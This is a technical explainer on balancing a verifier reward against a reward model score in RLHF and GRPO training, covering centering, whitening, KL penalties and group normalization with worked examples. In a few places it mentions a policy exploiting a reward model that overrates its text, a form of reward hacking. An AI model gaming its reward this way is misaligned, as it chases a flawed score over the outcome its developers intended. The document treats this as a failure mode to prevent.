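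The spread of the scores changes too, because it depends on the responses as well as on the reward model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, using responses from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of preference pairs and put all five on a common scale. The average variance within a prompt still ranged from 0.314, for the reward model trained on none of the Pythia model's responses, to 0.630, for the one trained only on them. Taking square roots gives spreads of about 0.56 and 0.79. With w_m = 0.5 and half the responses correct, the verifier's effective weight would be 64% with the first reward model and 56% with the second. Putting two reward models on a common scale therefore helps, but it does not guarantee that their scores will have the same spread on the policy's responses.

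Jiang and colleagues tracked the standard deviations of an accuracy reward and a length reward while training Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Both standard deviations fell during training, at rates that depended on the method used to combine the rewards. With their own method, the length reward's standard deviation fell almost to zero on the larger model. Both rewards always lay between 0 and 1, so even rewards with a fixed scale do not keep fixed effective weights.

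### Why dividing by the group's spread does not help

GRPO normally divides the centered total by its standard deviation, which in the example is 0.669 with the original scores and 1.676 with the larger ones. This divides both rewards' contributions by the same number, so it doesn't change their weights relative to each other.

| Response | Advantage after division, original scores | Advantage after division, scores × 4 |
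|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.52 | −0.06 |
| B (correct) | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| C (wrong) | −0.07 | 0.78 |
| D (wrong) | −1.57 | −1.61 |

Training still discourages A and reinforces C when the scores are large. Division multiplies the verifier's part and the score's part of each advantage by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. Hu and colleagues state more generally that the division rescales the whole group and keeps the relative weights of the rewards. Their own method changes only the divisor, which affects how strongly each group counts in the batch but not the ratio within a group.

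Ichihara and colleagues describe the problem using the correlation between each reward and the advantage. In the example, when the scores grow, the verifier's correlation falls from 0.82 to 0.42 and the score's rises from 0.67 to 0.96. Within a group, the division doesn't change these correlations. In the paper's own illustration, two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage.

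Dividing by the standard deviation can also make the problem harder to notice. Larger scores would otherwise produce larger advantages, which might show up as unusually large updates. After the division, the advantages always have a standard deviation of 1, even as a correct answer's bonus from the verifier shrinks. In the example, that bonus falls from 1.49 to 0.60, and it would approach zero if the scores kept growing. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) normalized the sum of two rewards this way in *Two is better than one*, and one reward dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten.

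In a uniform group, dividing by the spread cancels the reward model's coefficient altogether. Suppose all four responses were correct and had the same scores as before. The verifier would contribute nothing, and the advantages would be

w_m (m − mean of m) / (w_m s) = (m − mean of m) / s

or −0.39, 0.65, 1.17 and −1.43. They would be practically the same with w_m = 0.005 as with 0.5, as long as the constant that prevents division by zero is much smaller than w_m s. A developer who adds the score with a tiny coefficient, meaning it only to break ties, therefore gets full-sized updates from the reward model on every prompt where the responses all pass or all fail.

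*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) points out that rewards that nearly cancel cause a similar problem. Suppose two correct responses score 0.0 and 0.1 and two wrong ones score 2.0 and 2.1. With w_m = 0.5, the totals are 1.00, 1.05, 1.00 and 1.05. Their standard deviation is 0.025, so the advantages are −1, 1, −1 and 1. A score difference of 0.1 produces a full-sized update, and correctness has no effect on it. The effective weight formula would give the verifier 50% here, because it leaves out the covariance. The paper also says that the shared divisor lets the reward with the largest scale dominate, but the example shows that this imbalance exists before the division.

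### Why changing the KL penalty does not help

With a single reward, multiplying the scores by c has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by c, because the optimum depends only on the ratio of the scores to β. If the scores become four times as large, the developer can raise β from 0.5 to 2 and keep the old optimum. The gradient still becomes four times as large, which may call for a lower learning rate. The equivalence doesn't hold if GRPO divides the advantages by the group's spread and puts the KL penalty in the loss, because multiplying the reward then leaves the advantages unchanged and β needs no adjustment.

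With two rewards, β cannot undo a change in the scale of one of them:

w_v v + w_m × c × m − β × KL = c × [(w_v / c) v + w_m m − (β / c) × KL]

The factor outside the brackets does not affect which policy is best. Multiplying β by c restores the balance between the score and the KL penalty, but the verifier's coefficient is now effectively w_v / c. Suppose the reference model assigns A and C equal probability and β is 0.5. With the original scores, A's total is 0.4 higher, so the optimal policy makes the correct answer exp(0.8), or 2.2, times as likely as the wrong one. With scores four times as large, C's total is 1.4 higher, and the wrong answer becomes 16 times as likely as the correct one. Raising β to 2 reduces this ratio to 2. No positive β makes the correct answer more likely, because dividing the difference between the totals by β does not change its sign.

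Lowering w_m to 0.125 would restore the original preference. Reducing it much further would keep the score from outweighing the verifier in groups with both correct and wrong responses, but could slow learning on prompts that have no verifier. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when a reward model gives the policy's responses nearly the same reward, however accurately it ranks them. In their experiments, a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.111 improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones that separated the responses more. Their method did not divide by the group's spread, so a very small w_m would slow learning from the score in the same way.

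## Centering: choosing a zero point for the score

A reward model's offset cancels when the baseline is the mean of a group, but it still affects PPO's early updates, the output of nonlinear transforms, and how fixed values for failed responses compare with other scores. Centering gives the score a defined zero. Developers can center scores while training the reward model, afterwards by adding one constant, or during reinforcement learning, separately for each prompt.

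Centering methods differ mainly in whether they remove one offset shared by all prompts or a different offset for each. Suppose a reward model has an offset of +6 for a poem request and −2 for an arithmetic problem. Each prompt has two responses, one scoring a point above the offset and the other a point below.

| Response | Raw score | After subtracting one constant (2) | After subtracting each prompt's offset |
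|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, better version | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Poem, worse version | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Arithmetic problem, better answer | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| Arithmetic problem, worse answer | −3 | −5 | −1 |

The four raw scores average 2, and subtracting 2 from each still leaves the two prompts 8 points apart. With no other baseline, training would then reinforce the worse poem and discourage the better arithmetic answer. Subtracting 6 from the poem scores and −2 from the arithmetic scores removes the gap.

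### A penalty on the sum of each pair

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, proposed removing the offset of each prompt during reward model training. They add the squared sum of a pair's scores to the usual loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + η × (r_chosen + r_rejected)²

Here η is a small positive number. For the poem scores of 7 and 5, the sum is 12 and the penalty at η = 0.01 is 1.44, far more than the preference loss of 0.13. The penalty's gradient is the same for both scores, so it moves them together and leaves their difference alone. If the network could adjust each pair freely, both pairs in the example would end at 1 and −1. (The paper's own formula adds the penalty to an objective that training maximizes, which would push the scores away from zero. A developer who works with that objective should subtract the term.)

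They needed a common zero because they were combining scores from several reward models, such as by taking the median or minimum. Suppose three reward models give identical scores for a prompt apart from offsets of 0, +5 and −4. The minimum is then always the third model's score, purely because of its offset. The main experiments compare such combinations with single reward models and do not test the penalty by itself, so they don't measure how well it centers scores on new prompts.

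The penalty is available in TRL, a widely used training library, as `center_rewards_coefficient`. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* recommends a value of 0.01, but the penalty is off by default. In EasyDeL, another library, the documented default is 0.1. Training on the same data with default settings can therefore produce reward models with different offsets, depending on the library.

Even if a reward model is perfectly centered, its scores cannot be used to compare quality across prompts. Zero is the midpoint between the scores of the two responses that the annotator compared, so a pair of poor proofs for one prompt and a pair of excellent poems for another would both have a midpoint of zero. For a prompt outside the training data, the network must predict where that midpoint would have been, and its errors become new offsets.

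### Whether the penalty shrinks the scale

With only two responses per prompt, the penalty does not act directly on the gap between their scores. It can still change the gap indirectly, because the same weights produce the offsets and the gaps. A network can reduce a nonzero sum by shifting both scores, or by multiplying all its scores by a number between 0 and 1, which also shrinks the gap.

With more than two responses, the effect is direct. Suppose a dataset contains every pair from K ranked responses to one prompt. Adding up the penalties gives

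sum over pairs of (r_i + r_j)² = (K − 2) × (sum of squared scores) + (sum of scores)²

The first term vanishes when K = 2, but when K = 4 it remains even if the scores are already centered. For example, scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3 add up to zero, but the penalty is 40η, and doubling every score raises it to 160η. Centering alone cannot remove this penalty, so training also reduces the scale.

The coefficient then determines how large the scores become. If the labels always follow the ranking and the four scores stay evenly spaced, the gap between neighbors settles at about 2.1 with η = 0.01 and 0.86 with η = 0.1. Without the penalty, the gap would keep growing. On such data, switching from TRL's recommended value to EasyDeL's default without changing w_m would cut the reward model's contribution to a mixed reward by more than half.

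### A penalty on the average of a batch

The regularizer that Hong and colleagues used against overfitting is a weaker form of centering. They call it batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization. Instead of squaring the sum for each pair, it averages all the scores in a batch and squares the result:

loss = average preference loss + λ × (average of all scores in the batch)²

In the example, the average is 2 and the penalty is 4λ. Subtracting 2 from every score reduces the penalty to zero but leaves the prompts 8 points apart. The method therefore mainly removes the offset that all prompts share. Over many random batches, it also weakly penalizes differences between prompts, because some batches contain more prompts with high offsets. This effect is inversely proportional to the number of pairs in a batch, and they used 128.

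They tested it with λ = 0.001. The table shows how closely the reward models' rankings agreed with those of ArmoRM, which supplied the training labels, on prompts outside the training set (1 is perfect agreement).

| Base model | Familiar response writers: ordinary loss | Familiar response writers: with penalty | Unfamiliar response writers: ordinary loss | Unfamiliar response writers: with penalty |
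|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1B | 0.616 | 0.620 | 0.507 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.684 | 0.685 | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 0.679 | 0.702 | 0.609 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.587 | 0.611 |

The gains are modest and larger for the 3-billion-parameter models. The penalty must have produced them by changing what the networks learned about the responses, because moving the zero point does not change the order of responses to the same prompt.

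On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, raising λ from 0 to 0.01 increased accuracy on the hard comparisons from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on the easy ones from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. Other differences in training may have contributed to these changes, because the λ = 0 model was a checkpoint that another group had released.

The same caution applies to the policies trained with these reward models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following that corrects for length, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy had a win rate of 9.0% when trained with the regularized reward model and 8.4% when trained with the ordinary one. The regularized model also led to much shorter responses, averaging 1,337 in length instead of 2,180. But the training method compared two responses to each prompt and used one as the baseline for the other, so the offset canceled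 here too. These results are a reason to try the regularizer, but they are not evidence that centering helps reinforcement learning.

It is also unclear how the penalty affects the scale. By the formula, its gradient is the same for every score in the batch, so it does not directly change the gaps between scores. The paper's explanation instead gives a gradient proportional to each response's own score, which would follow from penalizing the average of the squared scores and would shrink the scale directly. Hong and colleagues found less variation in the network's internal states, but they do not report the spread of the scores. A developer who adds either penalty should therefore measure that spread again before reusing an old w_m.

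### A constant added after training

A developer who already has a reward model can center it without retraining, by subtracting its average score on a set of reference texts:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − average score of the reference texts

In its early work on human feedback, OpenAI centered its reward models before PPO training. For its 2020 work on summarization, it shifted the trained reward model so that the reference summaries in the dataset had a mean score of zero. For InstructGPT, in 2022, it did the same with demonstrations, which are responses written by its labelers. The TRL documentation still describes subtracting an average as common practice.

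The method requires one pass over the reference texts and doesn't change the differences between scores. It also makes zero easy to explain, since a score of zero equals the average for human-written text across the whole set of prompts. References for individual prompts can still score well above or below zero. In the example, if the reference poem scores 6 and the reference arithmetic answer scores −2, the constant is 2. After subtracting it, the poem scores 4 and the arithmetic answer scores −4, although both are human-written references.

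Subtracting a single constant helps most at the start of PPO, when a value function that predicts about zero has not yet learned the offset. But the value function may not start near zero. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) initialized theirs from the reward model. If such a value function keeps the reward model's output layer, the developer has to subtract the constant from its predictions too. Otherwise, centering will create the mismatch between predictions and rewards that it was meant to prevent.

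Each reward model checkpoint needs its own constant. A fixed constant also does not keep the policy's mean score at zero during training. In one run, Tao and colleagues saw the mean score climb from below 5 to over 30, so a constant chosen at the start would have been more than 25 points too low by step 100. Updating the constant would keep the mean near zero, but it would not have made the reward model's errors harder to exploit. Fu and colleagues tried subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. After one epoch, the policy's length-controlled win rate against its starting point was 0.03%, compared with 0.10% for the raw scores.

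### A baseline for each prompt

To remove the offset of each prompt without changing the reward model, a developer can subtract the score of another response to the same prompt. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sample k responses per prompt from the starting model before reinforcement learning begins, score them, and store the averages. During training, the reward is

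r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − average score of the k stored responses to x

A reward of 1 now means one point above what the starting model typically scored on that prompt. The offset b(x) appears in both terms and cancels, leaving a sampling error whose standard deviation is that of the stored responses' scores divided by √k. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the error is about 1 point with one stored response and about 0.5 with four. Each prompt's error stays fixed because its stored responses do not change, but it is small compared with the 8-point gap between the prompts in the example.

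Shen and colleagues trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters using PPO, with and without this baseline. GPT-4 preferred responses from the version with the baseline in 21% to 39% of comparisons, depending on the task, and those from ordinary PPO in 11% to 18%. The rest were ties. When human annotators decided the ties on the harmlessness task, the figures were 32% and 15%. The paper reports an advantage of roughly 20 points in human evaluation across tasks, but its human results for helpfulness are identical to those in another comparison, which is probably a copying error.

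They suggest that the baseline reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. This is doubtful. Take a reward of 1 or 0 that is wrongly 1 for a fraction c₀ of bad responses and wrongly 0 for a fraction c₁ of good ones. Its average is

c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁) × true reward

The factor (1 − c₀ − c₁) reduces the difference between good and bad responses whether or not the developer subtracts anything. Subtracting the stored average removes c₀, which is the same for all responses to the prompt. Subtracting any baseline that depends only on the prompt doesn't change which policy is optimal, so any benefit must come during training, probably from less noise and a value function that is easier to learn.

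Another possible reason is a change of scale, because their PPO implementation also divides rewards by a running standard deviation. In the example, the four raw scores have a standard deviation of 4.1, mostly because of the gap between the prompts. Subtracting each prompt's baseline reduces it to 1. Division would then make the difference between the two poems about four times as large as without the baseline, both in absolute terms and relative to the KL penalty. The experiment does not separate this effect from the benefit of a better zero point.

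Fu and colleagues also subtract the score of a reference response, but then pass the difference through σ. The result is the probability, according to the reward model, that an annotator would prefer the new response to the reference. They call this method Preference as Reward. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and PPO, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 70.8% against the starting model, while training on the raw scores brought the win rate down to 0.1%. That comparison changes both the zero point and the bounds, so their second experiment is better evidence for centering. They applied bounded functions to the scores with and without first subtracting the reference score, and the centered versions consistently had higher win rates. They also found that one reference response per prompt was enough.

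### When the group mean already does the work

GRPO already removes each prompt's offset, so centering the scores before adding them linearly has no benefit, and stored reference responses would only add overhead. This is consistent with Fu and colleagues' finding that their method made less difference with GRPO than with PPO, although they also attribute the benefit under PPO to bounded rewards that keep the value function stable.

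Centering also leaves the scale of the scores unchanged, so a wrong answer can still overtake a correct one.

A per-prompt zero is still useful with GRPO if the developer applies a nonlinear function before subtracting the group mean. Passing the raw scores in the example through σ leaves a difference of 0.006 between the two poems and 0.22 between the two arithmetic answers. Subtracting the shared constant of 2 first makes both differences 0.04, which leaves the reward model with almost no influence on either prompt. Subtracting each prompt's own offset instead makes both differences 0.46.

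The choice of zero point also affects how responses that cannot be scored, and so get a fixed value, rank against the others. Suppose such a response receives −2. With per-prompt centering, it ranks below both scored responses to each prompt. With raw scores, it ranks above the worse arithmetic answer, and after subtracting the shared constant, it ranks above both. A global constant that helps PPO at the start of training can therefore train the policy to produce unusable responses to prompts with low offsets.

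Per-prompt centering also makes the training curve easier to read. If the share of poems in a batch rises from half to three quarters, the mean raw score in the example rises from 2 to 4 even though the policy has not changed, while the mean centered score stays at zero.

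## Whitening: dividing the score by its measured spread

Unlike centering, whitening changes the scale of the scores. It divides them by their measured standard deviation, so a gap of 1 means one standard deviation whichever reward model produced the scores. The result depends on which scores the developer measures, when they measure them, and where in the pipeline they divide. Papers and libraries use "whitening" for several operations, and only some of them change the balance between a reward model and a verifier.

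### Operations that share the name

In each formula below, μ and σ are the mean and spread of whatever the operation rescales.

| Operation | Formula | Source of μ and σ | Place in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardizing scores once | m′ = (m − μ) / σ | A fixed sample of responses, scored before reinforcement learning | Directly after the reward model |
| Standardizing scores during training | m′ = (m − μ) / σ | The current batch, or a running record of past batches | Directly after the reward model |
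| Whitening token rewards | r′ = (r − μ) / σ + μ | The rewards of all tokens in a minibatch (the part of a batch used for one update) | After the KL penalty |
| Whitening advantages | A′ = (A − μ) / σ | The advantages of all tokens in a minibatch | After the baseline, just before the update |

PPO software usually gives each token its own reward, because it applies the KL penalty at every token and adds the score only at the last one. A 30-token response therefore has 29 small rewards and one that is usually much larger.

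"Normalization" and "whitening" mean different things in different sources, so a setting's name is a poor guide to what it does. Lambert uses "normalization" for bounding rewards between 0 and 1 and "whitening" for giving them zero mean and unit variance. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) uses "reward normalization" for standardizing scores with constants measured on the initial policy before PPO, and "reward whitening" for rescaling token rewards in each batch. A developer can find out what a setting does from its formula and the line of code where it runs.

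OpenAI's 2019 code for learning from human preferences used three of the four operations. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reproduced its learning curves and documented each step. To standardize the scores, the code sampled responses from the pretrained language model, scored them, and set a gain of 1 / σ and a bias of −μ / σ. If the sampled scores had a mean μ of 3 and a standard deviation σ of 2, the gain would be 0.5 and the bias −1.5, so a raw score of 5 would become 1. The code did this before and after training the reward model. It also gave a fixed reward of −1 to responses without a period in the right place, which on this scale is one standard deviation below the average sampled score.

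After adding the KL penalty, the same code whitened the token rewards in each minibatch and then restored their mean. In Hugging Face's example, this turns nine rewards ranging from 1.2 to 2.0 into values ranging from 0.05 to 3.15 and keeps the mean at 1.6. Finally, the code whitened the advantages without restoring their mean.

Meta whitened the scores themselves for *Llama 2* (2023). The scores were between 0 and 1, so Meta first applied the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which reverses σ and turns scores of 0.90 and 0.99 into 2.2 and 4.6. It then whitened the result and subtracted the KL penalty, with β = 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. The paper explains that whitening was meant to improve stability and balance the scores properly with the KL penalty, but it does not specify which statistics Meta used. Meta kept retraining its reward models as preference data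 arrived, so with raw scores, the relative strength of a fixed β could have changed with each new model. Some prompts used a safety reward model and others a helpfulness one. Meta whitened the scores from both together, which would have preserved any difference in scale between them.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes standardizing with the mean and spread of each new batch. (Its formula for the spread squares each score before subtracting the mean, which is probably a misprint and should not go into code.)

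### Defaults in current libraries

TRL's PPO has a `whiten_rewards` option, which is off by default. It acts on token rewards, so turning it on does not standardize the scores. TRL's PPO does whiten advantages, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) reports that the implementation describes this as important.

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* describes a method that takes a weighted sum of the reward functions, subtracts the group's mean, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Setting `scale_rewards=False` removes the division, and `scale_rewards="batch"` divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. Any division applies to the whole sum, so none of the three settings whitens the reward model's score on its own.

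*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) reports that most open-source PPO implementations standardize each score with the mean and standard deviation of a calibration dataset. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* documents a linear mapping between two ranges, clamped at the ends, which needs no measured spread. The training parameter guide for the verl library, *训练配置参数与指标说明*, says that all of verl's configuration files are in `verl/trainer/config`. However, a function can whiten its output without any setting that mentions it, so users of verl or OpenRLHF, another training library, should also check the advantage code of their installed version.

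### Why whitening a single reward may change nothing

With one reward model and a KL penalty, a developer who skips whitening can get nearly the same training run by adjusting other settings. Suppose the developer standardizes scores with mean μ and spread σ = 2, and uses β = 0.05.

1. Only the ratio of the scores to β affects which policy is best, so raw scores with β = 0.1 have the same optimum as standardized scores with β = 0.05.
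2. The value function learns the constant μ, which then cancels from the advantages.
3. The advantages from raw scores are now exactly twice those from standardized scores. Whitening the advantages removes the factor.
4. The value function trains on squared errors, which are four times as large with raw scores. Reducing the coefficient of its loss from 0.1 to 0.025 compensates.

Whitening the token rewards seems to matter even less. It divides the score and the KL penalty by the same number, so β needs no adjustment, and the remaining steps are the same.

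The argument is consistent with an experiment in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), which trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model with PPO. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation produced the same training pattern as leaving them alone, including the same instability. The 2019 OpenAI code partly automated the first adjustment by raising or lowering β to keep the KL divergence near a target.

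However, the argument is weaker for token rewards when responses vary in length. Restoring the mean after division adds a constant of μ − μ / σ to every token, so a longer response receives it more times. Suppose every response in a minibatch has 30 tokens, a final score of 3 and no KL penalty. The token rewards have a mean of 0.1 and a spread of 0.54. Whitening multiplies them by 1.86 and subtracts 0.086 from each, so about 22 extra tokens would cancel one point of score. With final scores of −3, whitening would instead add 0.086 to each token, and the policy would gain from writing more. A value function can learn to predict this effect, but the policy can still change its total reward by stopping earlier or later. The 2019 code avoided this by always generating a fixed number of tokens.

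This may help explain a result from Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, with and without token reward whitening. The whitened runs produced shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. At equal lengths, the two versions did about equally well, so whitening seems to have affected the length of the summaries more than their quality.

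### What changes when a verifier is added

The equivalence also assumes a single reward. In a sum with a verifier, standardizing the score gives

R = w_v v + w_m × (m − μ) / σ = w_v v + (w_m / σ) × m − constant

Dividing the raw score by σ changes its coefficient from w_m to w_m / σ, while the verifier keeps w_v. Neither β nor the value function can undo this change in relative weight, because both apply to the sum. If σ is fixed, the developer can get the same effect by dividing w_m by σ by hand. Standardizing makes this correction automatically when the reward model changes.

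Dividing by the spread can be a sizable correction. Huang and colleagues trained reward models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the same data with the same learning rate. They shifted the scores to give the reference summaries a mean of zero but did not rescale them. The standard deviations averaged 1.66, 1.36 and 1.91 over four random seeds. Without whitening, replacing the 2.8-billion-parameter model with the largest one would increase the score's contribution by about 40% at the same w_m.

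It also matters whether whitening happens before or after the sum. In the earlier example of four responses to a mathematics problem, A and B are correct, C and D are wrong, and retraining the reward model made every score four times as large. Suppose the spread of the scores on a fixed sample is 0.8 for the original reward model and 3.2 for the retrained one. With w_m = 0.4, whitening the score before the sum gives a coefficient on the raw score of 0.5 for the original model and 0.125 for the retrained one. Both models then produce the advantages in the middle column. The last column shows the retrained model when its raw scores are added with a coefficient of 0.5 and the sum is then whitened by a batch spread of 2.

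| Response | Score whitened before the sum (either reward model) | Total whitened after the sum (retrained reward model) |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| B (correct) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C (wrong) | −0.05 | 0.65 |
| D (wrong) | −1.05 | −1.35 |

Whitening the rewards after adding them together still discourages a correct answer and reinforces a wrong one, for the same reason that GRPO's division by the group's spread does not help. The same is true of `scale_rewards="batch"` and of whitening token rewards or advantages.

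Whitening before the sum doesn't determine a good w_m either. If w_m were 0.5 instead of 0.4, C's advantage would be 0.06 with both reward models, and training would slightly reinforce C. But with whitening, a coefficient that works for one reward model has a reasonable chance of working for the next.

### How batch statistics change the coefficient during training

If the developer measures σ again in each batch, w_m / σ changes at every step. Suppose the spread of the scores falls from 2.0 to 0.4 because the policy's responses become more alike. Whitening then multiplies score differences by 0.5 at first and by 2.5 later. With the weights fixed at w_v = 1 and w_m = 0.5, a wrong answer must initially score more than 4 points above a correct one to earn a higher total reward, but later only more than 0.8 points. If score differences were accurate log-odds of preference, people would have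 to prefer the wrong answer more than about 98% of the time at first, and more than about 69% later.

The table compares this with a σ frozen at its starting value of 2.0 and adds a case in which the spread grows to 8. It assumes that half the responses are correct and that all the spread is within groups.

| Current spread | Verifier's effective weight, frozen σ | Lead needed to overtake, frozen σ | Verifier's effective weight, batch σ | Lead needed to overtake, batch σ |
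|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50% | 4 points | 50% | 4 points |
| 0.4 | 83% | 4 points | 50% | 0.8 points |
| 8.0 | 20% | 4 points | 50% | 16 points |

Frozen statistics keep the number of points a correct answer is worth constant, and batch statistics keep the effective weight constant. A developer can't have both when the spread changes. Frozen statistics seem better when the spread shrinks, because a reward model that scores responses almost alike then has little influence. Batch statistics are safer when the spread grows, whether the cause is harmless or the policy has learned to produce text that the reward model overrates.

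Noise makes the problem worse when the spread of the scores shrinks. Suppose the scores contain random errors whose own spread stays at 0.3. The errors account for 2% of the variance when the total spread is 2.0 and 56% when it is 0.4. Under batch whitening, their contribution to the total reward grows from 0.075 to 0.375, while with a frozen σ it stays at 0.075. In uniform groups, however, GRPO's own division still enlarges small score differences to full size, so a frozen σ helps only if the developer turns that division off.

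The spread measured from a batch is also uncertain. For n independent, roughly normal scores, its relative standard error is about 1 / √(2(n − 1)), which is 27% for 8 scores, 9% for 64 and 3% for 512, the batch size Meta used for Llama 2. Responses to the same prompt are not independent, so the error can be larger than this for a batch of 64 responses to 8 prompts. These errors shift the score's coefficient even when the policy has barely changed.

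### Running statistics and clipping

A running estimate reduces this noise but reacts slowly to changes. Suppose each new batch has a weight of 1% in the variance estimate, and the true spread drops suddenly from 2.0 to 0.4. The estimated spread is still 1.25 after 100 batches and 0.59 after 300. The score's multiplier therefore rises gradually from 0.5 towards 2.5 instead of jumping there.

Measuring the spread over all past scores can fail in a different way, because it counts changes in the mean as spread. Suppose the mean score rises about as much as in Tao and colleagues' hard-to-verify run, so that half the recorded scores have a mean of 5 and half a mean of 30, each half with a standard deviation of 2. The combined standard deviation would be 12.7, and dividing by it would give the score less than a sixth of the influence it would have if divided by the current standard deviation of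 2. This might accidentally protect the policy from a reward model it is exploiting.

| Statistics | Noise in the coefficient | Response to drift | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | None after the initial measurement | None | Growing scores outweigh the verifier |
| Running | Low | Delayed | Drift in the mean can inflate σ |
| Each batch | High in small batches | Immediate | Shrinking spread amplifies noise |

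Clipping limits standardized scores to a range from −δ to δ, usually to stop single outliers from dominating an update. It works less well with batch statistics, because an outlier raises the standard deviation that divides every score. Suppose 63 scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a 64th response scores 20. The batch's standard deviation rises to 2.67, and the outlier's standardized score is 7.4. Clipping with δ = 3 reduces the outlier to 3, but the spread of the other 63 scores has already shrunk to 37% of its original size. With a frozen mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, clipping also reduces the outlier to 3, and the other scores keep their full spread.

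Clipping makes all scores beyond the same bound equal. With a frozen mean of 5 and spread of 2, a policy whose scores averaged 30 would average 12.5 on the standardized scale. If the bound were 3, nearly every response would receive 3, and the reward model would have almost no influence. Even without drift, a tight bound can discard much of the information in the scores. With δ = 0.3, about three quarters of normally distributed scores lie outside the range, so most responses receive either 0.3 or −0.3.

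*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* tested that bound among others. The bound kept training stable for a while, but the KL divergence and other warning signs continued to rise, suggesting that the policy would collapse later. Looser bounds led to higher rewards in the second half of training but did not improve results in human evaluation. The paper recommends a loose bound together with other constraints. Its final recipe standardizes and clips scores using the historical mean and variance, then subtracts a KL penalty. Training with this recipe remained stable for 10,000 steps. That is encouraging for running statistics, but the recipe also changed several other parts of PPO, and the experiments used a reward model with no verifier.

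For a mixture with a verifier, frozen statistics are probably the best starting point, because they keep a correct answer worth the number of points the developer chose. This recommendation rests mainly on arithmetic rather than on an experiment comparing the options. The developer should still track the current spread and treat any new measurement of σ as a deliberate change to w_m.

### Differences between prompts inflate the spread

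The constants depend on which responses are sampled to compute them. The 2019 code sampled from the pretrained model, whose responses may vary far more in quality than those of a policy that has already learned to follow instructions. Dividing by that larger spread would give the reward model less influence than intended. Sampling from the starting policy, on the prompts that training will use, gives a more relevant σ.

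Even then, an ordinary standard deviation includes the offsets between prompts, which raised the spread of the poem and arithmetic scores from 1 to 4.1. After division by 4.1, the two-point gap between the poems contributes 0.24 to the total reward at w_m = 0.5. GRPO then removes the offsets that made σ so large, but the score's contribution stays small.

*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* found a related problem when scoring separate segments of each response. Early segments had systematically lower scores, so standardizing all segments with one mean and one spread gave the early ones strongly negative rewards, and training did not produce a good language model. The paper instead estimated the mean and spread from each segment's position in the response.

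For prompts, a simple remedy is to subtract each prompt's mean score before measuring the spread across the sample. The gap between the two poems then contributes 1.0. But every prompt still has the same divisor, so the reward model has more influence on prompts where its scores are farther apart.

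## Normalizing each reward separately within a group of responses

Developers who use GRPO can give each prompt its own divisor by standardizing the scores and the verifier's rewards separately within each group before adding them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, proposed this as a replacement for GRPO's usual advantage calculation. The name stands for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, and the paper links to implementations for the TRL, verl and NeMo RL libraries.

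### Standardizing before adding

GRPO normally adds the rewards and then standardizes the total. GDPO reverses the order, in three steps.

1. Standardize each reward within the group:

   z_v = (v − group mean of v) / group standard deviation of v

   z_m = (m − group mean of m) / group standard deviation of m

2. Multiply the results by their coefficients and add them:

   A = w_v z_v + w_m z_m

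3. Standardize these sums over the whole batch, with a small constant ε to prevent division by zero:

   A_final = (A − batch mean of A) / (batch standard deviation of A + ε)

Each standardized reward averages zero in every group, so the batch mean is already zero and the third step only divides every advantage by the same number. This doesn't affect the balance between the verifier and the reward model. The step is meant to keep updates from growing as a developer adds rewards, since the sum of n uncorrelated standardized rewards has a standard deviation of √n. When Liu and colleagues left it out, some runs failed to converge.

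The table uses the same four responses to a mathematics problem, with w_v = 1 and w_m = 0.5. The reward model scores are 0.2, 1.0, 1.4 and −0.6 before retraining and four times as large afterward. The last column gives the advantages before the batch step.

| Response | Add, then standardize: original scores | Add, then standardize: scores × 4 | Standardize, then add: either scale |
|---|---|---|---|
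| A (correct) | 0.52 | −0.06 | 0.80 |
| B (correct) | 1.12 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| C (wrong) | −0.07 | 0.78 | −0.41 |
| D (wrong) | −1.57 | −1.61 | −1.72 |

The last column is the same for both reward models because standardizing cancels any positive factor c and any offset b:

((c × m + b) − (c × mean of m + b)) / (c × s) = (m − mean of m) / s

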